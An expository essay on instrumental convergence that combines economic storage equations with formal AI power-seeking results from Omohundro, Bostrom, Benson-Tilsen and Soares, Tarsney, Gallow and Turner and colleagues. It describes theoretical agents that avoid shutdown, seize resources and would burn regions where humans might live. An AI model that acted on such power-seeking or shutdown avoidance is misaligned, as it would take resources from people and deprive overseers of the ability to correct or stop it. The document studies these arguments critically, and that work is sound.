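# Does an agent's reason to acquire resources depend on whether stored resources compound?

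## What compounding means, and what acquiring resources means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A hospital, a religious order and a chess program have very different goals, but each could do more with extra money or electricity. Many writers conclude that almost any capable agent, whatever its goal, has reason to acquire resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument about artificial intelligence (*The Basic AI Drives*, 2007). Most of the debate since then has concerned AI systems, but the argument, if it holds, should also apply to other agents, such as farmers and squirrels.

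Resources differ, though, in what happens to them after an agent acquires them. Money in a bond grows, gold in a vault stays as it is, and fish left on a quay is worthless within days. An agent that acquires something today for use next year needs it to last until then. For decades, economists have studied how stored resources change over time, in models of household saving and grain storage. The philosophers and computer scientists who write about instrumental convergence have mostly asked whether resources are useful at all. Combining these two lines of work takes a few concepts and one equation.

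### Goals, means and choices

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). Getting a boat to the island would be an instrumental goal for that machine. Wealth can be either kind of goal. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) models a household that gets satisfaction from being rich as well as from spending, so it wants money partly for its own sake. Instrumental convergence concerns the other case, in which stored resources are valuable only for what the agent can eventually do with them.

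Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and the second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because an agent usually cares about several things at once. Neither claim establishes how much of these things an agent would pursue, since nearly everyone wants a salary but very few people want to run the world.

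Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a way to make the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" exact. An agent is given a random goal, drawn by a method that favours no outcome over any other, and chooses between two positions, one of which gives it more of the supposed means. The means is convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that position. A weaker version requires only that the agent be no less likely to choose it, and a much stronger one requires that it do so with probability one. Money, energy and computing power could meet the strongest test if they improved an agent's chances of achieving any end at all, though Tarsney concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

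Tarsney predicts what such an agent will choose by assuming that it maximises *expected utility*. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. A fair coin toss for 10 units of utility or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 4.

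*Curvature* measures how quickly the utility of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. Economists usually assume that it does fall, and a common formula for utility is u(c) = c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where c is consumption and ρ is the curvature, also known as relative risk aversion. (At ρ = 1 the formula is undefined, and a logarithm is used instead.) The value of one more unit is then c^(−ρ). At ρ = 0, an extra sack of grain is worth the same to a rich agent as to a poor one. At ρ = 1, doubling consumption halves the value of the next sack, and at ρ = 2 it cuts it to a quarter. Curvature is called risk aversion because it also determines how much an agent would give up to avoid a gamble. If an agent has an even chance of getting 50 sacks or 150, then with ρ = 0 it values the gamble at the average, 100 certain sacks. With ρ = 1 it would swap the gamble for about 87 certain sacks,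 and with ρ = 2 for 75.

The *discount factor*, β, is the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to this one. At β = 0.95, a reward 20 periods away counts for about 36% of the same reward now. If rewards keep arriving forever and β is 1 or more, the total can be infinite, and the agent then cannot rank one plan above another. Machine learning papers write the discount factor as γ, which some economics texts use for curvature.

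Most of the formal work on power-seeking in AI uses a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. The states are configurations of the board, the actions are moves, and when a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state with no exit.

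That definition doesn't include a stock of resources, but a modeller can add one by making its size part of the state. Economists do this routinely. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024), a lecture text, has a saver and a shopkeeper among its first examples. The saver's state is current wealth, and the action is how much of it to spend. The shopkeeper's state is the number of goods on the shelf.

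### The stock equation

What remains is to describe how a store changes from one period to the next. The rule is short:

**next stock = R × (stock − consumption) + new income**

The agent starts the period with a stock and consumes some of it. The rest is multiplied by the return factor R, and then new income arrives. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*, use this equation to study how households get rich, letting R, β and income all vary at random. Economists still use it, for instance in *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026). In the basic version the agent can't consume more than it has, but other versions allow borrowing.

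When R is above 1, the stock *compounds*, so each period's gain is larger than the last. A hundred units at R = 1.05 gain 5 in the first period and more than 12 in the twentieth. When R is exactly 1, the stock stays the same size. When R is below 1, it spoils, and it is easier to use the loss rate δ, the share of the stock lost each period, so that R = 1 − δ. Economists who model commodity markets use essentially the same equation. In Gouel, Ma and Stachurski's *Interest Rate Dynamics and Commodity Prices* (2023), the supply of a good is what remains in storage after spoilage plus the new harvest.

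Here is what happens to 100 units if the agent consumes nothing.

| Return factor | After 20 periods | After 100 periods | After 20 periods, with 5 new units each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1.05 (compounds) | 265 | about 13,150 | 431 |
| R = 1 (keeps) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| R = 0.95 (spoils) | 36 | less than 1 | 100 |

The bottom entry in the last column is odd because the store stands still. At a loss rate of 5%, a store of 100 loses 5 units a period, exactly what comes in. In general, a spoiling stock with a steady income can't settle above income divided by δ, however frugal the agent is. To hold 200 units at that loss rate, the agent has to bring in 10 every period. A stock that doesn't spoil has no such ceiling, whether or not it compounds.

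The case R = 1 with no income is a standard classroom exercise in which an agent has one cake and must decide how fast to eat it. In QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, part of an online economics course, the solution is to eat the fraction 1 − β^(1/ρ) of whatever is left each period. With β = 0.95 and ρ = 1.2, that is about 4.2%. If ρ rises to 2, the fraction falls to 2.5%, because an agent with more curvature has a stronger preference against eating a lot early and little later. So even a stock that never grows can be worth holding for a long time.

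Even if a stock grows, holding it may not be worthwhile for an impatient agent, who discounts the future. With R = 1.05 and β = 0.95, 100 units become 265 after 20 periods, but each counts for only 36% of a unit today, so together they are worth about 95 now (leaving curvature aside). The result depends on the product βR, which is 0.9975 here. *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model* (2017) similarly combines the loss rate δ and the interest rate r into one factor, (1 − δ)/(1 + r), because a merchant who stores grain loses some of it and also forgoes interest on the money tied up in the stock. If both rates are 5%, the factor is about 0.90.

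Storage can also have a cost. Gouel and colleagues charge the storer a fee for each unit, which works much like a lower R. With a *fixed* cost, the agent pays the same amount each period for holding anything at all, such as the wage of a guard who watches a vault however full it is. The equation becomes next stock = R × (stock − consumption) + new income − F, where F is the fixed cost and is zero for an agent that holds nothing.

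Suppose R = 1.05, F = 5 and no income comes in. A stock of 100 earns 5 a period, which all goes to the guard, so it stays at 100. A stock of 150 reaches about 233 after 20 periods. A stock of 50 earns too little to cover the wage, shrinks faster and faster, and is gone in the fifteenth period. The dividing line is F/(R − 1), here 100. A store that starts above it compounds and one that starts below it runs out, even though the return factor is the same. If R is 1 or less, there is no such line, and without income the guard's wages eventually use up any store.

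*Acquiring* here means doing something that makes the next stock larger than it would otherwise be. An agent can do this by gathering more income or by consuming less of what it has. Economic models mostly take income as given and deal with consuming less. In the AI literature, acquiring usually means gathering resources, and sometimes seizing them. Gathering also involves a sacrifice, because it takes effort, time or materials that the agent could have used directly for its goal. Either way, the agent gives up something now for a larger stock later, and R determines how much of that stock remains when the agent wants it.

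### Four questions in one

"Does an agent have reason to acquire resources?" can mean several things, and the answers can come apart.

**Does the agent want any stock at all?** Holding nothing is sometimes sensible. An agent with a reliable income of fresh food and no way to preserve it may do best to eat the food as it arrives. The owner of those 50 units may also do best to keep none of them, unless there is a way to get past 100 quickly.

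It is much easier to show that almost every agent would like a little more of something than to show that it would like a great deal more, even if getting it greatly harmed everyone else. Thorstad illustrates this difference by contrasting a salary with a bank robbery. The curvature of the agent's utility function matters here because it determines how quickly the value of each additional unit falls as the agent acquires more.

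An agent can have a good reason to acquire resources but no reason to start yet. Suppose it needs 100 units in period 20 and none before then. If stored units compound at 5% per period, storing 38 today is enough. If they neither grow nor spoil, it must acquire all 100, and any date before the deadline is equally good. If they spoil at 5% per period, it would have to store 279 today, so it would do far better to wait and gather 100 at the end, provided they are still available.

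A store may stop growing because spoilage has caught up with income, even if the agent wants more. It may also stop because the agent has enough. Whether a determined maximiser can ever have enough is disputed. Bostrom describes a machine that has to make only 32 paperclips but keeps gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything relevant to its goal.

Writers disagree about what matters most to an agent's reason to acquire resources. Omohundro and Bostrom start from the idea that more resources almost never hurt. Turner and colleagues look instead at how many options an agent keeps open, and conjecture from their theorems that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources. Many economists emphasize returns and patience, and some results in growth theory show that a single path of accumulation is best for almost any goal. Others focus on uncertainty,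 which can make it reasonable to store resources even at a loss, or on the value of waiting before acquiring anything.

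## The view that more resources never hurt

Suppose someone offers an agent ten free sacks of grain, and the grain spoils at 5% a year. After 20 years, fewer than four sacks are left. If the agent has any use for grain, it is still better off than if it had refused, and if it has none, it can discard the sacks. This assumes what economists call *free disposal*, which means that an agent can ignore or discard what it holds at no cost. With free disposal, extra resources may not help but can't do harm, and the return factor affects only how much they help. The earliest arguments for instrumental convergence depend on this idea, and none of them requires stored resources to grow.

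### Why an agent would want more

Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that AI systems will want space, time, free energy and matter because more of these helps with almost any goal. The standard example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. It has a reason to get more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that an agent will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

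Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that agents will prefer to acquire resources quickly, because they can then use them for longer and can stop others from taking them first. Neither reason depends on compounding. For example, suppose an agent has 20 years to work and a new computer loses 5% of its capacity each year. If the agent gets a new computer at the start, it receives the equivalent of about 12.8 years of computing at full capacity. If it waits ten years to get a new one, it receives about 8.

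Grain is different, because an agent can eat each sack only once and gains nothing by owning it for longer. But rivals can still make it sensible to take grain early. Suppose grain spoils at 5% a year in the agent's barn, while other people take 10% of what remains in the field each year. If the agent stores a hundred sacks, it will have about 60 after ten years, compared with about 35 if it leaves them in the field.

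Bostrom argues that a machine would have reason to keep acquiring resources even after it had plenty, such as enough computing power to run its own mind. People gather far more than they need to survive, and Bostrom attributes much of this to status and other social concerns, but a machine without those concerns would still have uses for more. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of other stars to work out better uses for the planet and to protect it.

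The argument also depends on how many resources an agent must use to acquire more. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. An agent that could build one could settle much of the observable universe with a single successful launch, so it might take another star system even if the benefit were tiny. Bostrom allows that the benefit of additional resources may decline steeply, but he expects the resources needed to acquire them to keep declining too.

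Impatience wouldn't end the expansion either, as Bostrom explains in a footnote. Suppose that a probe launched in period t costs c and brings in resources worth v one period later, and that c and v stay the same. Seen from the start, the launch is worth β^t × (βv − c), where β is the discount factor. The factor β^t shrinks the cost and the benefit equally, so if the launch is worthwhile in the first period, it is still worthwhile in the thousandth. This is true even when the agent's territory is growing too slowly to make up for the discounting. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume an agent controls can grow only about as fast as the cube of the time elapsed, which is eventually slower than any fixed rate of compound growth. With a discount factor of 0.95, growth becomes too slow after about 58 periods.

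Bostrom doesn't extend this conclusion to every agent. Agents that lack efficient ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that getting more isn't worth the investment. The same may be true of an agent with equally powerful competitors, especially if those competitors started earlier and have already claimed the accessible resources.

### A model in which stores keep but don't grow

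Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to turn these arguments into mathematics. Their model divides the world into regions, each of which is in one of a finite number of states. In every time step the agent takes one action in each region, which may change that region's state. The agent also holds a set of resources, which we can picture as separate items such as a drill or a can of fuel, and it allocates some of them to regions. What it can do in a region depends on what it allocates there. An action may use up its resources, give them back or produce new ones. The agent then has:

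**next pool = resources left unallocated + resources that come back from the regions**

Resources the agent sets aside neither grow nor decay from one step to the next, which corresponds to a return factor of exactly 1. The agent also doesn't value resources for their own sake. It has a *final-state goal*, which ranks only how things end. It adds up a score for the last state of each region, and a can of fuel still in the pool at that point adds nothing.

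Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe resources in this model as "never detrimental". An agent with an extra drill can do everything it could do without one, because it can leave the drill unused. But this doesn't yet show that the agent will acquire a drill.

For that, Benson-Tilsen and Soares need what they call a *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region in which every action returns all the resources it used and at least one action also produces something new. Suppose the agent has a drill and doesn't care what happens to a nearby ice field. If a step of drilling there returns the drill and produces a can of fuel, that is a cheap lunch. A *free lunch* requires no starting resources, like fuel lying on the ground. Their example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate that energy back. Their formal definition is stricter than this example because every step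 must return the resources it used. A panel that takes two years to generate the energy used to make it would qualify only if a step lasted at least two years.

Suppose an agent has an optimal plan, and there is a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to that uses only resources the plan doesn't need elsewhere at the time. By Theorem 1, there is then an optimal plan in which the agent produces new resources in that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this by adding the drilling to the original plan. The drill comes back after each step, so the rest of the plan never runs short. Every other region ends up the same, and the agent doesn't care about the ice field, so the new plan scores exactly as well as the old one and the agent could just as well leave the ice alone.

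Theorem 2 breaks the tie by assuming the fuel has a use. Suppose the agent can score at most 10 elsewhere without anything from the ice field, and at most 14 with the fuel. If the fuel arrives when the agent needs it, every optimal plan involves producing something in the ice field, because a plan that produces nothing there can score at most 10.

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares about the ice field. Suppose the agent prefers the ice undisturbed, but the best and worst states of the field differ by only 3 points. The agent can use the fuel to gain 4 points elsewhere, so every optimal plan still includes some production at the ice field. If the difference were 5 points, the theorem wouldn't apply, and whether the agent drilled would depend on how much damage the drilling did.

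An agent can have a decisive reason to acquire resources even in a world where nothing compounds. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems guarantee only one productive action, not that the agent will take everything in the region. Their model also makes acquisition unusually easy. The agent acts in all regions at once, so acquiring resources in one never takes it away from work in another, and because only the final state counts, it loses nothing by waiting. Tarsney objects that results which depend on such specific assumptions can provide only limited support for a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves call the model simple and note that it assumes an agent that can find the best possible plan, which no real system could do.

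### The Bit Universe

In their worked example, the Bit Universe, the agent does take nearly everything. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, where X represents disorder. In each step the agent can burn one cell per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Its final score is the number of 1s, weighted by how much the agent cares about each region.

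Suppose region H has a weight of 0 and contains four cells that the agent could burn, while region A has a weight of 1 and contains four 0s. Without touching H, the agent could burn two of A's cells and use the energy to change the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four cells in H instead, it can change every cell in A and score 4, which is more than any other plan would score.

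Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all the cells in H or all but one. A plan that leaves two of them unburned can always be changed to score higher. If a 0 remains outside H, the agent can burn one of the spare cells to change that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains outside H, the agent must have burned at least one cell there, because H hasn't supplied enough energy to change m zeros. It could have burned a spare cell in H instead and kept the cell outside. If the kept cell is a 0, the second spare cell provides the energy to make it a 1.

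The exception for a single cell allows for ties. If A had five 0s, the agent could score 4 either by burning all of H or by burning three cells in H and one in A.

The agent burns all of H only because A has at least m zeros, which gives it enough uses for the energy. If A contained two 0s and two 1s, the agent could burn two cells in H, change both 0s and have a perfect score. Burning the rest of H would be harmless but pointless. Energy in this universe also lasts until the agent uses it. If it leaked away, the agent would do better to burn each cell just before it needed the energy.

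H isn't protected by a positive weight either, even though that means the agent cares about it. The agent will then leave at most one 0 there and will burn the other cells or make sure they are 1s. It may even sacrifice a cell in a region it cares about more to save one in a region it cares about less. Suppose three regions with weights of 1, 2 and 3 each have one usable cell, containing a 1, a 0 and a 0 respectively. The agent gets its best score, 4, by burning the 0 in the region with weight 2 and using the energy to turn the 0 in the region with weight 3 into a 1. Burning the existing 1 instead would give it a score of 3.

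Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what would happen if humans lived in H. Some critics expect a powerful AI to leave people alone because space has so much energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent could take the energy in both places. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it contain about a hundred million more. Anyone claiming that the agent would leave this energy alone would have to show that it isn't worth collecting. This reply is good as long as the agent has further uses for energy. An agent that had already achieved its goal would have no reason to take the rest, like the agent with only two 0s to change.

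### Adding options can't make the best one worse

Tarsney's argument does without regions and resource pools. Instead, it compares the sets of *lotteries* an agent can choose from in different positions. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome, such as a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. Let L be the set of lotteries available in one position and L′ the set available in another, and let u(l) be the expected utility of lottery l. If L′ contains everything in L, then:

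**the highest u(l) in L′ ≥ the highest u(l) in L**

The best lottery in L is also in L′, so an agent with the larger set can always choose it. This holds for every utility function, however the agent got the extra lotteries. For example, an agent that can discard grain for free can accept ten sacks and still do whatever it could have done without them. The argument fails if storage carries a compulsory fee, because the agent can no longer get back to where it started.

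Tarsney calls one position more powerful than another, in the sense of *inclusion*, if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Proposition 1 is that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Suppose one train ticket is valid to Lyon or Milan, and another is valid to Lyon, Milan or Vienna. If the agent's preferences are random and it likes no two cities equally, there is a one in three chance that Vienna is its favourite, in which case it chooses the second ticket. Otherwise the tickets are equally good and it picks one at random, so overall it chooses the second ticket two times in three.

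The general proof has the same structure. No utility function favours the smaller set. For any lottery only in the larger set, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller one, and a random agent has a positive probability of having one of those functions. But an agent whose favourite is Milan wouldn't pay anything for the ticket that adds Vienna.

*Interiority* is a more demanding condition. The larger set must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can improve slightly on every lottery in the smaller set, whatever it wants. Suppose one position offers only an equal chance of each of the three cities. The other lets the agent move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any city to any other. Unless it likes all three equally, the agent can do better by moving probability from its least favourite city to its favourite. According to Proposition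 2, a random agent will, with probability one, choose the position that is more powerful in this sense.

Such an agent will also accept some risk to get the adjustable lottery. If it values the cities at 1, 0.5 and 0, the equal lottery is worth 0.5 and the adjustable one is worth 0.6. It would therefore give up the equal lottery for a gamble that has up to a one-in-six chance of sending it straight to its least favourite city and otherwise gives it the adjustable lottery.

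Tarsney treats survival and information in a similar way. A dead agent has only one lottery available, whatever happens without it, and a living agent could roughly reproduce that lottery by doing nothing. An agent that learns something can still act as if it hadn't. Money and energy satisfy interiority only on the idealised assumption that they help with every end, which fails for a hermit who values poverty.

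Most real choices also close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option's set of possible outcomes contains the other's. Tarsney tries to extend the comparison to these cases by ignoring which outcomes each option allows. A ticket to Lyon or Milan would then count as less powerful than one to Vienna, Prague or Warsaw. If interiority is suitably adapted, a random agent is still more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, but is no longer certain to.

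This approach has a limit, because Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no ranking of every possible position by power, even with ties allowed, could predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely at about 11% each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster chooses the first position, where it can rule the disaster out. An agent that cares about only one outcome chooses the second, where that outcome is more likely. Which position random agents tend to choose depends on how many of them are easy to please, and we can't infer that just from not knowing their goals.

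The problem largely disappears for an agent that could get close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent, whatever its goal. If its other prospects are worth 0.5, on a scale where its best outcome is 1 and its worst is 0, it would accept up to a 50% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at absolute power. If they are worth 0.95, it would accept no more than 5%. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power and seeking it is usually risky. Storage may also matter, because a store that spoils can grow only to a certain size on a steady income, and an agent that depends on one may never accumulate enough to make absolute power a realistic prospect.

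### Is the claim true by definition?

The philosopher Gallow warns in *Instrumental Divergence* that some claims of this kind are too easy to establish. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is valuable by definition. But free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena are valuable in the same sense, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will devote themselves to either.

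In practice, resources and options have drawbacks. A longer menu takes longer to read, and having more choices than other people can cause resentment. Like Thorstad, Gallow argues that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Trying to become a billionaire, for example, would take too much time and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources it didn't need for the errand. Unlike the agent in the Bit Universe, it wants to avoid delay. Some people reply that acquiring things would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the agent's goals, which are supposed to be unknown.

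There is also a disagreement about what counts as an outcome. One set of lotteries includes another only if acquiring a resource and then ignoring it leads to the same outcomes as never acquiring it. Gallow prefers to include the agent's own choices in the description of an outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might care about having taken a break to collect fuel, even if it never used the fuel. Under that description, collecting the fuel and then ignoring it leads to a different outcome from never collecting it, so neither set includes the other.

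Gallow then asks what an agent with random desires would do. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, so it has no general tendency to gather resources. When there are three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average, and averages tend to be moderate. A guaranteed outcome may be wonderful or terrible, so it is more often either the best or the worst option. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses the least chancy of three acts about 38% of the time and the most chancy about 29%. This preference for less chancy acts doesn't clearly favour acquisition, since new resources and abilities can make the future harder to predict.

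When choices come in sequence, Gallow finds two further tendencies, one to preserve one's present desires and another to choose acts that allow more choices later. Such acts can also leave someone with more resources, but they don't have to. For example, someone who spends half their savings on a pilot's licence may have more choices and less money.

Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but thinks they are still interesting, partly because they imply that agents will make sacrifices and take risks for a better position. This helps to distinguish energy from birthday candles, because hardly any agent would take a noticeable risk to get a candle, even though a free one never hurts an agent that can throw it away.

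How much risk an agent would accept for a resource does depend on the return factor. Suppose an agent's prospects are worth 0.5, and each unit of energy it holds in 20 years will add 0.001. It can get 100 units now, but only by accepting some risk of its worst outcome, which is worth 0. If the energy compounds at 5% a year, the agent should accept a risk of up to about 35%. If the amount of energy stays the same, the limit is about 17%, and if it spoils at 5% a year, the limit is about 7%.

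## The view that open options matter more than stocks

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent has a pool of resources, such as drills and fuel. The model in Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* has no such pool, only states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. In this model, an agent is in a strong position if it can reach many different states and stay in the ones it prefers, and money is useful only if it helps the agent do this.

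A traveller can make one journey and cares only about where it ends. A ticket to any of ten cities costs €60. With €58 the traveller has to stay at home, while with either €60 or €600 there are eleven cities to choose from, including home. A year's interest at 5% would turn €58 into €60.90 and make ten more cities available, but interest on €600 would add none.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have:

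**POWER(s, β) = (1 − β)/β × the average of [V(s, β) − R(s)]**

V(s, β) is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − β)/β turns the sum into an average per period, which keeps it from growing without limit as β approaches 1.

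In their main example, an agent can shut down, go left or go right. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the agent shuts down, it stays in one state forever and gets the same reward every period. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2.

On the right there are two states, and the agent can stay in either. It settles in the better one. The better of two random rewards is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of either state is 2/3.

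There are also two states on the left, but the agent can stay only in the lower one and must return to it immediately after visiting the upper one. Starting from the lower state, the agent gets the better of the two rewards in the first period and the lower state's reward, which averages 1/2, in the second. This pattern repeats, so the POWER of the lower state is (2/3 + β/2)/(1 + β), which is about 0.59 when β = 0.95 and falls towards 7/12 as β approaches 1. The second state adds less here than on the right because the agent can't stay in it.

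With these random rewards, an agent that can settle in any of n states has a POWER of n/(n + 1). A second option adds 1/6, but a tenth adds less than 1/100. So by this measure, an agent gains a lot from having a few good options and very little more from having hundreds.

Whether one state has more POWER than another can depend on β. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's blog post explaining the theory, gives an example with two roommates. The one who chooses today's ice cream shop has more POWER if β is close to 0, and the one who chooses where they will live next year has more if β is close to 1. Turner also points out that agents don't gain POWER forever. Like consumers who save money in order to spend it, they eventually give up some options to get what they want.

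### What "most goals" means

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If the only goal we considered was to be shut down, the dead end would have the most POWER. To avoid relying on a particular draw, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible order. They call the resulting set of reward functions an *orbit*. They say that most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as favour the second.

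Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate this with a simplified version of Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The game can end when a ghost kills the player or when the player gets a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so twice as many goals favour staying alive. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

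This method counts every assignment equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### What Turner and colleagues prove

Proposition 6.9 applies at any discount factor. It compares two actions and requires that everything the agent could do after the second have a counterpart among what it could do after the first. In the example, going right meets this condition when compared with going left. On both sides, the agent can alternate between two states or stay in one of them, and on the right it can also stay in the other. For most reward functions, going right therefore leads to at least as much POWER as going left and is at least as likely to be optimal.

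The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then exchanging the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so those that favour left can't be in the majority.

The result about POWER also requires that the agent be unable to return to its starting point after going left. The result about optimal actions also requires that each side be reachable only by choosing it at the start. The most demanding requirement is that the counterparts match period by period. If the agent had to walk down a corridor before reaching the states on the right, those states would no longer match the ones on the left. The match also fails if an agent spends a year gathering fuel before it starts work, even if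 the fuel gives it more options later.

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing because it applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on the long-run outcome, such as the agent staying in one state or repeating a cycle forever. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the remaining outcomes don't overlap with either set, then most reward functions make the larger set at least as likely to contain the best outcome.

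For any given state, therefore, most reward functions will lead the agent to settle elsewhere if it has several other states to choose from. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so the agent will tend to avoid it. A Pac-Man player who runs into a ghost gets the "game over" screen forever, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes.

But an agent that cares only about its long-run average would accept a thousand years of misery to make its permanent situation very slightly better, so it has no reason to mind how long it takes to gather resources. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as β approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at β = 1 also leads to strictly more when β is close enough to 1. They leave to future work how the actions that are usually optimal at β = 1 relate to those that are usually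 optimal just below it.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents, with β close to 1, will usually gather resources as a way of gaining power, and that other agents will be worse off as a result. Their proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but don't establish that a larger stock gives an agent more lasting options. In the traveller's case, a larger stock does so only up to €60. Their model also has only one agent, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. They mention turnpike theory, a branch of economics in which certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, but only as a parallel.

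### When seeking power is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that the definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that agents seek it, even though POWER measures how well they can achieve their goals. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, which Turner published online as TurnTrout (2019), presents their example as a choice of career.

A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. The student can still go to college after trade school, but not the other way round. A very patient student therefore has a POWER of 3/4 at trade school, with three careers available, and only 2/3 at college. But if each career is equally likely to be the student's favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that it requires only college. Going straight to college is therefore the better choice for most goals, even though trade school gives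 the student more POWER.

The two measures disagree because POWER averages how well the student can do, whereas the other measure counts the goals that favour each choice. A student who wants the third career gains a lot from trade school, which raises the average, but there are fewer such students. TurnTrout concedes that the example "kills any hope" of proving that agents always seek the states with the most resources or power. Where an agent should go depends on where it starts, and a powerful state may be too far out of the way.

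Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem when an irreversible choice leads to two separate sets of lasting outcomes, one of which contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends to give more POWER and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common. The student doesn't face one, because both schools lead to the same two college careers.

### Agents that aren't perfect

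The original theorems assume the agent always finds the best plan. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with *retargetability*. A way of making decisions is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever the rewards or other settings make it lead to death, reassigning them would make it lead to survival. If there are n such reassignments, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

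This holds even if the agent isn't clever. For example, a program might take a number from 1 to 6 and let Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. It is retargetable, and five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A program that always steers Pac-Man into the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing its settings doesn't change the outcome.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. An early learning algorithm, DQN, can't find its way out of the first room, so no change to the rewards will make it leave. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms and gets a different positive reward for each type of item. The first room contains a key and the others contain a sword. If the algorithm stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values will make it leave.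 Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms are generally easier to redirect this way, and so will show stronger tendencies to seek power.

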